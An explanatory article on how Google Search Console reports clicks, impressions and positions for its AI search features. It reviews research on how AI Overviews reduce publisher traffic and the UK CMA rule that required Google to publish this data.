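# Click data for AI features in Google Search Console

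## What Search Console measures and where AI results fit

Google Search Console is a free tool that shows site owners how their sites perform in Google Search. On 1 December 2026, Google began adding separate figures for clicks from its AI features: AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in the Discover feed. Google announced the change in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), two days before the compliance date of a UK rule that required such data.

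### The tool

Search Console's users range from hobbyists to large publishers. Google's *The new Search Console Insights report is here* (2025) is written for content creators, bloggers and site owners who are not data experts. At the professional end, Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked the new AI figures for a set of websites on the day Google released them and used them to advise publishers.

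An owner registers a site, or part of a site, as a "property", and Search Console reports on each property as one unit. Most of the relevant figures are in the Performance report, which has a chart and a table. By default, it shows clicks and impressions (counted showings of a link) for the past three months. The owner can add other metrics, group the table by page, country or search term, and filter the results, as Google's *Performance report (Search results)* explains.

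Since June 2026, Search Console has also had two generative AI reports, one for Search and one for Discover. Google confirmed in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) that the overall Performance report still includes their data. A click from an AI Overview therefore appears in both a generative AI report and the Performance report, and an owner who adds those two reports together counts it twice.

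### What the AI features look like

An AI Overview is a summary that Google's Gemini models write from web pages. It appears at or near the top of the results page, with links to its sources, and more than 2 billion people a month use the feature, according to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). Many searches produce no overview. Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, said that one appears only when Google's systems determine that it adds something to the normal results. Google retired that guide at the start of December and moved its content into a newer one, according to *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026).

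Links in an overview appear as small icons after individual statements and, on desktop, as a panel of source cards to the right of the text. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025) noted that the cards change when the reader clicks a link icon, and that the same search a minute later may bring up different cards. In the screenshots in Practical Ecommerce's *Search Console's New AI Data Is a Start*, the reader has to click "Show more" to see the full answer and "Show all" to see the full set of sources.

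Google has rearranged these links repeatedly during 2026. In May, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced more links right next to the relevant text, so that an answer about a California bike trip might link to a touring guide beside the bullet point on terrain. Hovering over such a link on a desktop now shows a preview of the site, and many answers end with suggestions for further reading. In October, Google began placing inline links higher up more often and added image thumbnails to the closing "Dive Deeper" links, according to *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links* (Li, 2026). A new layout can raise or lower a site's impressions and clicks even when the site itself stays the same, so anyone comparing its figures over time has to take these changes into account.

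AI Mode is a separate, conversational form of Google Search. Users open it from a tab, get an AI-written answer with links, and can ask follow-up questions. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), written when AI Mode was an opt-in test, gives the example of someone who asks for a comparison of cats and dogs, then types "Which one lives longer?" and gets an answer that is still about cats and dogs. Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique* describes a layout in which a sidebar links to 20 source pages and icons at the ends of paragraphs lead to the same pages. AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, so the same question can bring up different links in each.

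Discover is a scrolling phone feed of cards that Google picks to match the user's interests, without the user entering a search. An ordinary card has a title, a few lines of text and an image, and tapping it opens the source page. Discover's AI features present information that Google has drawn from web pages, with links to those pages. The links may be standard cards or appear in a sideways-scrolling carousel.

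### One question, several searches

Both AI Overviews and AI Mode may use a technique that Google calls query fan-out, in which the model turns one question into several related searches and runs them at the same time. Google's current guide for site owners gives the example of a user who types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The model might then run separate searches for herbicides that suit a lawn, ways to clear weeds without chemicals, and ways to keep them from coming back.

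*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a Google document that describes how an AI Overview gets its links. Google's systems first check that the ranked results for the user's query are relevant, and pass snippets from those pages to the model. The model may then run related searches to cover other parts of the question. It writes an answer from what it has found and cites pages that support the answer. Finally, the systems choose which supporting links to show and how, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and diverse sources.

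A page on herbicides can thus earn a link in an answer to someone who never typed the word. One answer can also link to several pages of the same site, each supporting a different part of the answer, which matters a good deal when calculating the site's figures. The background searches should add nothing to those figures, since their results go to the model and Google counts only links that a person has seen or could have seen.

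### What counts as an impression

Google explains its counting rules in the help page *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* and warns that they may change. For an ordinary result, Google counts an impression whenever the link is on the current page of results, even if the user never scrolls down to it, as long as seeing it takes no extra click. Scrolling away and back during one search does not add a second impression.

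For AI Overviews, Google adds the condition that the user must scroll or expand the link into view. A source that stays behind a "Show all" button should therefore not count. Practical Ecommerce, however, took remarks by John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for Google, to mean that such links count whether or not the searcher sees them. Search Engine Journal reported that Mueller confirmed the opposite, that a link which needs opening counts only once the user has opened it. That account matches Google's written rule and is the safer reading. It would also explain why owners who open every panel in an AI Overview find their site there more often than the report suggests.

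According to TechWyse's *Google's John Mueller Clarifies How Impressions Are Counted*, Mueller explained that a link to a page triggers an impression, so an answer that only names a brand gives that brand's site no impression. He was unsure whether a site's small icon, shown alone, would include a link.

The stricter rule for AI Overviews affects any comparison with ordinary search. If a site's link is ninth on a results page and the searcher leaves after reading the first three, Google still records an impression for it, even though it had almost no chance of a click. Google records no impression for a link deep inside an AI Overview that the searcher never expanded. All else being equal, this makes the share of impressions that lead to clicks higher for AI Overviews than for ordinary results. It is hard to tell how much higher, because Search Console does not separate the links people saw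 from those that were merely on the page.

### Clicks and click-through rate

Google generally counts a click when a user follows a link to a page outside Google Search, Discover or News. If the user comes back and clicks the same link again, Google still counts one click, but it counts a click on a different link separately. *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the help text that Google updated for the December release. That text applies the same idea to AI features, defining a click as a user clicking through to the site from one of them. Click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, so a site with 200 impressions and 3 clicks has a CTR of 1.5%.

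Some links in AI answers cannot produce a click in this sense. In April 2025 Google confirmed to Search Engine Roundtable (*Official*, 2025) that it had turned some terms inside AI Overviews into links to further Google searches. Google calls these links query refinements and records no clicks or impressions for them because they lead to Google's own pages. *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web* (Southern, 2026) also distinguishes link displays by where they lead. A user can therefore open panels and follow linked terms inside an overview without any site gaining a click.

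### Position

Position is Google's measure of how high a link appeared on the results page, with 1 at the top. An AI Overview has a single position, which applies to every link in it. "Basically an AIO counts as a block," Mueller said in the exchange covered in Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies*. If the overview comes first on the page, the most prominent source and the last card in the expanded list both have position 1.

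This can distort the average position in the ordinary Performance report. For each search, Google takes the highest position where a property appeared, then averages those positions across searches. A site that was second for one search and third for another has an average position of 2.5. If a site's ordinary link is eighth and an overview in first place also links to it, the site's position for that search is 1 once the user has brought the overview's link into view, even though its ordinary ranking has not changed. Google lists only clicks, impressions and CTR as metrics for the AI report itself, so that report does not include position.

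Google assigns positions in AI Mode even though it has no list of ten results to rank. When AI Mode data entered Search Console in June 2025, Google published rules for its clicks, impressions and positions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* and Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode traffic data comes to Search Console* both covered these rules. Google determined position as it does on an ordinary results page, where each block has its own position. By August 2026 the help page no longer had a separate line on position in AI Mode, leaving only the general rule that all links within one element share that element's position.

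### Follow-up questions

Each follow-up question in AI Mode counts as a new search, and Google assigns the impressions, clicks and positions in the new answer to that new query. If someone asks three questions about cats and dogs in one conversation, and all three answers show a link to the same veterinary site, the site gets three impressions. If the person clicks only once, the CTR is 33%. If they had read one long answer instead and clicked once, the CTR would have been 100%. Longer conversations can lower the CTR even when the same number of people visit the site.

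### Counting by property and by page

The AI report for Search can give two different click-through rates for the same events, and both are correct because Google counts impressions differently in the chart and the table of pages. According to the report's help page, *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, Google counts by property in the chart, so two results from one site in the same AI feature make a single impression. In the table, Google counts each page separately.

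Take one AI Overview that links to two pages of a site, both of them in view, and a searcher who clicks the first.

| Where the figure appears | Impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, counted by property | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Table, first page | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Table, second page | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Table, both pages added up | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The gap grows with the number of a site's pages in each answer. If a site appears in *N* answers, with an average of *k* of its pages in view in each, and receives *C* clicks, the chart gives a CTR of *C*/*N* and the added-up table gives *C*/(*kN*), provided that nobody clicks two of its pages in one answer. With 1,000 answers, 30 clicks and an average of 1.5 pages, the chart gives 3% and the table 2%. Fan-out makes a *k* above 1 more likely for sites that cover many aspects of a subject, so their two rates should differ most.

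Only the page view of the table works this way. When the owner groups the table by country, device or date, Google counts by property again, and when the owner filters the chart by web address, Google counts the chart by address too. On a large site, the page rows can add up to more than the chart total because of the double counting, or to less because the table stops at 1,000 rows and leaves some pages out.

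For Discover, Google counts data by page in both the chart and the table. Two AI results from one site in the same feed count as two impressions, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Discover)*. An impression counts only when the user scrolls the link into view, and scrolling past it again in the same session doesn't add another. A site's headline CTR therefore has a different denominator in the Discover report than in the Search report, so a difference between the two doesn't necessarily mean that readers behave differently.

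## 2023 to May 2026: AI results without figures of their own

Google put AI-written answers into Search in May 2023, and for the next three years it gave site owners no separate figures for them. At first Search Console left out the links in those answers. Later it counted them, but only as part of the totals for web search. People outside Google had to estimate how AI answers affected clicks.

### From no tracking to blended totals

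Google's AI answers began as the Search Generative Experience (SGE), a test in Search Labs, where users sign up to try early features. Liz Reid, who headed Google Search by 2025, told the trade journalist Barry Schwartz that SGE was just a Labs experiment and that Google then had no plans to integrate it with Search Console. More than three years later, Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative AI Features Report* that Google had refused to release click data for its AI features ever since.

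In August 2023, Glenn Gabe, who follows Google Search closely, found a site that appeared both in the row of links at the top of an SGE answer and eighth in the ordinary results. A link at the top should have had position 1, but Search Console showed only position 8 and did not reflect the site's appearance in the AI answer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Performance Reporting Not Tracking Search Generative Experience Yet* (2023).

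In March 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to some US users who had not opted in. Search Engine Land's *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface* quoted a spokesperson who said the test covered "a small percentage of search traffic". That month a marketer asked about Search Console and was told that SGE results in Search Labs still did not appear there, Search Engine Roundtable reported. In mid-May Google made AI Overviews a default part of Search in the United States. Search Console came to include their links, but only in the web search totals.

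Google handled AI Mode the same way a year later. Search Console had no data for AI Mode when it first reached US users, and John Mueller of Google said that reporting would come as part of the rollout, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Reporting Coming To Search Console*. On 17 June 2025 Google confirmed that the totals now included AI Mode, and told Search Engine Roundtable that site owners would not be able to see its data separately. Gabe complained that the Performance report now grouped ordinary links, featured snippets (extracts that Google shows above the other results), AI Overviews and AI Mode together under web search.

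Site owners badly wanted a Search Console filter for AI Overviews. In September 2025 a contributor with expert status in one of Google's forums announced one, with a screenshot that turned out to be fake, and the news spread within hours. Mueller said that Search Console had no such filter, as Search Engine Roundtable's *No, Google Search Console Did Not Add An AI Overviews Filter* (2025) reported.

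### Why a blended total hides AI clicks

The difficulty is simple arithmetic. Total clicks are ordinary clicks plus AI clicks, and Search Console gave only the sum.

Suppose a site has 10,000 impressions and 300 clicks in one month, and 15,000 impressions and 300 clicks in the same month a year later. Its CTR has fallen from 3% to 2%, but the owner can't tell why from these totals. AI Overviews may have added 5,000 impressions and no clicks, while the ordinary links did as well as before. AI Overviews may instead have added 5,000 impressions and 100 clicks, while the ordinary links lost 100 clicks. Or the site may have begun to appear low on the page for 5,000 more searches, for reasons unrelated to AI.

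Breaking the totals down by page or by search term did not solve this. If a page was cited in an overview and also ranked third in the results below it for the same search, its row in the table combined the clicks on both links. A site owner could run the search to see whether an overview appeared, but could not find out which link earlier visitors had used.

Publishers mostly wanted to know about displaced clicks, the visits they would have received if Google had not shown the AI feature. A separate count of AI clicks would have shown how many visits came from AI features, but not how many were displaced, because logs only record visits that happened. To estimate displaced clicks, researchers have to compare searches that have an AI answer with similar searches that don't, and their results depend on how similar the two sets are.

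### Google's account of its traffic

Google's executives denied that AI answers were taking traffic away from websites. Nick Fox, a vice president for Search, said on a podcast in May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving", according to the trade site PPC Land. Google made its fullest statement in August 2025, in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*.

That post said that total organic (unpaid) clicks from Google Search to websites had been "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", which it defined as clicks where the user doesn't quickly go back. Google attributed the stability to people searching more, asking longer and more complex questions, and seeing more links on the page. It conceded that someone who asks for the date of the next full moon may read the answer and leave. It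 also acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic while others, such as forums and sites with videos or first-hand reviews, gained. It argued that reports of dramatic overall declines often rested on flawed methods, isolated examples or losses from before the AI features existed.

Google published no data with these claims. The post gives no click or search counts, no percentage change, no threshold for "quickly", and no split between clicks from AI features and clicks from ordinary links. Google had the complete records, so the claims may well be accurate, but nobody outside the company could check them.

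They are also compatible with a large effect on clicks per search. Total clicks are the number of searches times the average clicks per search. If searches grow by 25% and clicks per search fall by 20%, the total stays the same. A publisher whose readers ask the same questions as before gains nothing from the extra searches and loses 20% of its clicks. Google's claim of a stable total and the publishers' complaints could therefore both be true.

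The trade group Digital Content Next, whose members include the New York Times and Condé Nast, had asked 19 member companies about their search traffic in May and June 2025. Digiday reported that their referrals from Google were declining year over year. These companies have a stake in the dispute, and a decline at 19 large publishers cannot disprove a claim about the whole web, because Google said that traffic was moving between sites. The figures also do not isolate AI Overviews.

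### Estimates from search marketing firms

The most widely quoted estimates came from companies that sell products or services for search marketing. Ahrefs sells software for tracking search rankings, including a filter that finds searches with AI Overviews. Its first study, in April 2025, estimated that the top-ranking page lost 34.5% of its clicks. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) repeated the study with newer data.

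Law took 300,000 keywords (search terms). Half of them triggered an AI Overview in December 2025, and the other half were informational searches that did not. For each keyword he used aggregated Search Console data to work out the desktop CTR in December 2023, before AI Overviews, and in December 2025. These are the averages for position 1:

| Keywords | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
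| Without an AI Overview | 7.57% | 3.89% | −49% |
| With an AI Overview by December 2025 | 7.26% | 1.57% | −78% |

The headline figure of 58% compares the actual CTR of keywords with an overview to Law's estimate of what it would have been without overviews. The CTR of keywords without an overview fell from 7.57% to 3.89%, which is 51.4% of its earlier level. Law assumed that the other keywords would have kept the same proportion if Google had never introduced overviews, which gives an expected CTR of 7.26% × 0.514 = 3.73%. Their actual CTR was 1.57%, which is 58% lower.

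The correction for the general decline is a strength, since a plain before-and-after comparison would have given 78%. But the 58% estimate assumes that both sets of keywords would have declined at the same rate without overviews. Google chose which searches got an overview, presumably those that a short text can answer well, and such searches might have lost more clicks than others anyway. The comparison group also lost half its CTR, which is a little worrying. Law attributes that loss to other features that answer questions on the results page, but if those features spread unevenly across the two sets, the 58% includes part of their effect.

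Another problem is that links inside an overview share its position in Search Console, usually 1. If Ahrefs relied on those positions, its average for the "top-ranking page" includes pages that Google only cited inside the overview, which may get far fewer clicks than the first ordinary result. Law doesn't describe any step to exclude them. The estimated loss is smaller further down the page, at 51% for position 2 and 19% for position 10.

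Law writes that an AI Overview "correlates with" a 58% lower CTR, and later that overviews "reduce" it by 58%. His data support the first wording.

Seer Interactive, an agency that sells search marketing services, followed the same kind of figure month by month. An edition from November 2025, based on 42 client organisations, had found that organic CTR on searches with an overview fell 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. The next edition ran from January 2025 to February 2026 and drew on 2.43 billion impressions, spread over 5.47 million queries, for 53 brands. As Goodwin, in *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery*, reported, CTR on searches with an overview hit a low of 1.3% in December 2025 and was back at 2.4% two months later. (Search Engine Land, which published Goodwin's article, belongs to Semrush, another seller of search marketing software.)

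CTR on searches without an overview rose as well, from 2.8% in early 2025 to 3.8% in February 2026. Seer Interactive advised content teams to focus on these searches because the people making them are more likely to click.

The recovery could come from a change in which searches show overviews rather than a change in how people behave. For example, if three equally common kinds of search have CTRs of 1%, 3% and 5%, and Google at first shows overviews only for the 1% kind, searches with an overview average 1% and the rest average 4%. If Google then extends overviews to the 3% kind, the averages rise to 2% and 5%, although nobody clicks any more or less than before. Seer's data cannot rule out such a shift, and Google's use of overviews did vary a great deal by type of search. Seer found them on about 95% of comparison searches, 86% of questions and 5% of searches with an intent to buy.

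Seer also compared pages by whether the overview cited them. Cited pages had a CTR of about 2.1%, uncited pages on the same kind of results page about 0.9%, and pages on searches without an overview about 3.3%. Google tends to cite pages that it already considers relevant and good, and people may click on those more often anyway, so the citation itself may not have caused the difference between cited and uncited pages. Because the data was blended, Seer also could not tell whether the extra clicks landed on the citation or on the page's ordinary link.

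Ahrefs and Seer therefore both compare groups that Google's selection created, which weakens their comparisons. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that Google does not publish its criteria for showing an overview, so researchers cannot fully adjust for them.

Comparisons over long periods are also difficult because people were taking questions to chatbots. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) followed 45,386 US households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. After a household started using ChatGPT, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly. By weeks 20 to 30, they had fallen by about 39% of their earlier average, relative to households that adopted ChatGPT later. Households choose when to adopt, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of the drop. Even so, the mix of Google searches probably changed between December 2023 and December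 2025, and Law's method corrects for this only if the mix changed equally in both of his keyword sets.

### What people did after searching

Pew Research Center recorded what people did in their browsers instead of using Search Console. It published its first results in July 2025, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, by its researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), gives a fuller account. Pew monitored 900 US adults, recruited to represent the population, throughout March 2025. The participants made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of searches had an AI Overview.

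People clicked a search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. The 1% figure was among the few direct measurements of AI clicks available outside Google. It is not a CTR in Search Console's sense because it is divided by visits to results pages, not impressions.

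Chapekis and colleagues tried to address the selection problem with a regression, a statistical model that compares searches while holding some of their features constant. They controlled for the length of the query, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. The main coefficient still implies that the odds of a click are about half as high when an overview appears, and the gap narrows somewhat for longer queries. However, query length and grammar only roughly indicate what a person wants, and the researchers say their data cannot support claims about cause.

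Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the original searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an overview by then. They recorded at most three sources per overview, so they didn't count clicks on any other sources as citation clicks. PPC Land reported that Google dismissed the 2025 results as the product of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

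### Hiding the overview at random

A randomized experiment avoids the selection problem because it assigns people at random to see overviews or not. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. The remaining 295 got AI Mode for every search.

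The extension also noted when Google would have shown an overview to someone in the group that never saw one. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare like with like, and they could use all other searches as a check, since hiding overviews should make no difference there. Their April draft gives these averages:

| | Control group | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, overview triggered | 0.38 | 0.61 |
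| Clicks per search, no overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without a click, overview triggered | 72% | 54% |
| Searches without a click, no overview triggered | 50% | 47% |

An overview thus cut clicks to outside sites by 38%. Where Google triggered no overview, the small difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In a June 2026 revision, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%.

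They counted clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the results page, so the 38% is a net loss that already accounts for clicks on the overview's own links. Agarwal and Sen later wrote that citations in overviews brought in only about 8% of all clicks.

The loss is smaller across all searches, because overviews appeared on only about 42% of them. The figures in the April draft imply that the control group made about 0.53 clicks per search and would have made about 0.62 without overviews, a fall of around 15%. This percentage is more useful for understanding total traffic, and it grows if Google shows overviews more often.

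Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, and the first ordinary result lost the most clicks. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference. Google decides where to place overviews, so this pattern may partly reflect the kinds of search involved. The pattern does not fit well with Ahrefs' finding of losses at every position down to the tenth, though the two analyses define position differently.

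The experiment also bears on Google's claims of August 2025. If overviews mainly spared people pointless visits, the remaining clicks should have been better. Agarwal and Sen compared how often people pressed the back button, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything more, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups. Google's claim covers all of its traffic over a year, including phones, so the experiment doesn't refute it, but it weakens the explanation that overviews filter out poor clicks. People with overviews also didn't search more than people without them, though two weeks may be too short to show a difference, since habits formed over a year and a half don't disappear as soon as overviews are removed.

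The participants were paid volunteers in one country who used the web a lot, and all of them were on desktop computers. The percentage could well differ on phones, where an overview fills more of the screen.

In a second experiment, summarised by Lazuk (2026) in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*, Wang, Gleason and colleagues randomly changed Google Search for 1,100 people. Removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to an outside site by 8.8 percentage points. Agarwal and Sen's April figures imply a similar effect. Hiding overviews raised that share by 18 points on the 42% of searches where Google would have shown one, which is between 7 and 8 points overall. The similarity of these results, from two teams with different participants, is the best reason to believe that the effect is real and roughly this large.

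There is less evidence on AI Mode. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people who got only AI Mode clicked through to outside sites 18.8 points less often and used rival search engines more. Agarwal and Sen found 0.36 clicks per search in AI Mode against 0.53 in the control group, but they treat this result as exploratory because so many participants dropped out or bypassed the extension. Both experiments forced AI Mode on people for every search, and people who choose to open the AI Mode tab may have different kinds of questions.

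Baseline click rates differ so much between studies that only comparisons within each study are very informative. In Pew's data, about one in seven visits to a results page led to a click on a result. Shi and colleagues found that 31% of Google queries were followed by a visit to an outside site, and the share was about 41% in Agarwal and Sen's control group. The studies use different samples and different rules for what counts as one search.

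### Google's rollout as a natural experiment

Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but in the European Union only in 2025. This gap created a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control separates people almost as an experiment would. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used it to study Wikipedia, comparing about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and about 530,000 with their French versions from December 2023 to December 2024.

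The reasoning resembles Law's. Average monthly visits from search engines to the English articles fell from 4,222 before the rollout to 3,559 after it, or 84.3% of the earlier level. Visits to the German versions fell to 89.2% of their earlier level. The ratio of the two percentages is 0.9455, so English visits fell 5.45% relative to German. They fell 4.82% relative to French. This comparison is fairer than one between different keywords because both sides cover the same subjects and Google's rollout by country determined the date of the change.

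The comparison still assumes that English and German traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant break when they pretended that the rollout had happened in March 2024. They also calculated that the result holds for unrelated drift of up to 40% of the largest monthly shift before the rollout in the German comparison, and 35% in the French one, which is not a very wide margin. A shorter comparison with Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5%, which they use only to support the direction of the effect.

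The 5% fall and the 38% from the field experiment describe different things. The Wikipedia figure averages over everyone who reached an English article from a search engine, and only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the entire loss occurred there, it would amount to roughly 13% of American search visits. Many of those visits came from searches without an overview, so the loss where one did appear would be higher. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also suggest that Wikipedia may have been affected less than a typical publisher. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes how they measure referrals.

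Reddit seems to have fared differently from Wikipedia. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares Reddit's general communities, which AI Overviews draw on, with those marked as unsafe for work, which they exclude. Average daily comments rose from 105 before May 2024 to 115 afterwards in the general communities and fell from 32 to 29 in the excluded ones. Other changes at Reddit could have affected the two kinds of community differently, and comments don't directly measure visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan offer a plausible reason for the difference between the two sites. Wikipedia already ranked near the top of many ordinary results, so it had clicks to lose. Reddit often ranked lower, and a citation in an overview could show it to people who would not have scrolled that far.

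## October 2025 to June 2026: the UK rule that required click data

On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, ordered Google to give websites separate figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features. The order is part of the publisher conduct requirement, a legally binding rule on how Google treats websites' content in AI search. It took effect on 3 December. Until then, Google chose which figures to release.

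### From designation to binding rule

The CMA acted under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose regime for large technology firms began on 1 January 2025. Before it can set rules for a firm, the CMA must designate the firm as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity, meaning that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. According to the case timeline in *Google's general search and search advertising services*, the CMA opened its investigation into Google on 14 January 2025 and began consulting on a proposed decision on 24 June. It designated Google on 10 October and, in its announcement, put Google's share of UK searches at more than 90% (CMA, 2025).

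The designation covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Discover feed, but not Google's Gemini chatbot or the separate Google News app. It gave the CMA the power to impose conduct requirements, which are rules on how Google must behave. It was not a finding of wrongdoing and placed no immediate duties on Google. *Choice screens and data dreams*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that the CMA can also make "pro-competition interventions", which address the root causes of market power.

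On 28 January 2026 the CMA began consulting on four draft conduct requirements, which covered publishers' content, fair ranking, user choice and data portability. Google, publishers and others can object to a draft before the CMA decides, and a draft does not bind Google. The CMA must also show that each requirement serves one of three objectives in the Act, is of a type the Act permits, and is proportionate. It based the data duty on a power to make a designated firm give its users clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information.

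The 3 June decision made the draft rule on publishers' content legally binding. If the CMA suspects a breach, it can use formal powers to demand information, commission a report from an outside expert or open an investigation. It can also change or revoke the rule, and must keep reviewing whether to do so.

This was the first conduct requirement that the CMA had imposed on any firm. *The Tiger Awakes*, by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the CMA's press release called the requirement a "world-first". Steptoe also notes that it goes beyond the European Union's Digital Markets Act. Both descriptions concern the rule as a whole, so they do not establish that the CMA was the first regulator to require click data. The European Commission was still investigating Google's use of online content for AI when the CMA made its decision.

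### Why the CMA wanted separate figures

The CMA set out its case in its January consultation document, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). In data from 13 news and press publishers' responses, Google Search and Discover supplied 37% of online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined, though Google disputed the CMA's referral figures. Publishers who depend on Google this much have no realistic option but to let it crawl their pages, and Google was using the same pages to write AI answers.

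The CMA wanted publishers to be able to withhold their pages from AI answers while staying in the ordinary results. Publishers cannot make that choice sensibly without knowing how many visits the AI features send them, which Search Console did not show in January 2026. They also could not easily count for themselves how often their pages appeared in AI answers, because Google's terms of service forbid collecting its results pages automatically.

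Google had better evidence than anyone outside the company, from a randomised experiment on searches that would trigger an AI Overview. The experiment found that showing the overview reduced clicks to publishers' sites. The CMA removed the percentage reduction from the published document as confidential, along with the proportion of referrals from results pages with an overview that came through the ordinary links below it. The experiment resembles Agarwal and Sen's, but Google can experiment on far more searches, so its unpublished estimate is probably much more precise.

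### The data Google must provide

The binding text on data is a single sentence. In the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must provide "clear and detailed metrics on user engagement" with publishers' content where it uses that content in its AI search features. The sentence does not mention clicks. The regulator spelled out the metrics in a companion document, the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*:

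| Data | What the CMA expects |
|---|---|
| Impressions | Data on when Google displays a publisher's content in an AI feature, including where the feature credits the publisher |
| Clicks | Click-throughs to the publisher's website from links in AI features |
| Click-through rate | The percentage of users who click a link to the publisher when an AI feature has displayed its content |
| Referral information | An easy way for the publisher to identify clicks from AI features and so assess their quality |

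Google may take a different approach from the notes if it can show the CMA that it complies with the Notice, and it must report how far it has followed them. The duty to provide clicks is therefore a little weaker than if the Notice itself named clicks, though it is hard to see how Google could measure "user engagement" without them.

The CMA defined click-through rate as a percentage of users, which is slightly imprecise because one user can produce several impressions. It presumably meant the usual ratio of clicks to impressions, since the notes later use those terms.

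Google must give each publisher its own figures, separate from those for ordinary results and for search features that don't use generative AI. It should provide them through a widely accessible platform such as Search Console. It may combine the figures for its AI features. *The publisher conduct requirement*, a one-page CMA guide from August, describes the metrics as "aggregated across features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode". The notes do not specify a breakdown by page, search term or date, which leaves open how detailed the "detailed" metrics must be.

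Referral information, unlike the totals in Search Console, has to show whether a specific visit came from an AI feature or from another part of Google Search. The publisher can then use its own analytics software to see what visitors from each do on the site.

Suppose a publisher gets 20 subscriptions from 1,000 visits through AI features and 100 subscriptions from 10,000 visits through ordinary links. Visitors from AI features subscribe 2% of the time and the others 1%, so a click from an AI feature is worth twice as much to this publisher. Google had published no data with its 2025 claim about "quality clicks". With referral information, publishers could check whether clicks from AI features are better on their own sites.

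### Which users and publishers the rule covers

The rule applies to AI answers shown to people in the UK, and Google may rely on the location that a person's device reports. "Publisher" means anyone, in any country, who makes content available on the web, so a Canadian food blog is entitled to figures on its UK readers. The rule does not entitle British publishers to figures on their readers abroad, which is a serious gap for some of them. The Guardian, for example, earns 38% of its revenue overseas.

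The CMA settled on this scope after the consultation. Google had objected that the draft might cover foreign publishers' content in answers to people outside the UK. The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), ties the duties to the user's location, which Google already monitors. It still covers foreign publishers, so that all sites competing for UK readers have the same options. Google may choose to comply more widely. The News Media Association, whose members publish around 900 British news titles, had worried about the use of British content in AI services abroad, which the final rule does not cover.

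The duty to provide data also covers only Google Search. Publishers can withhold content from the Gemini assistant under the same rule, but Google does not have to tell them how many clicks Gemini sends. The CMA reasoned in January that competition from other providers should encourage Google to inform publishers about services such as Gemini. It saw no such competitive pressure in search.

### Deadlines and checks

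Most of the rule took effect six months after the decision. Google has three more months to let publishers withhold individual pages.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early July 2026 | Google's plan for complying is due |
| 3 December 2026 | The data duty and most other duties take effect |
| 3 January 2027 | Google's first compliance report is due |
| 3 March 2027 | The duty to offer page-level controls takes effect |
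| 3 July 2027 | The second compliance report is due, with yearly reports after that |
| 10 October 2030 | The rule ends, unless the CMA changes or revokes it earlier |

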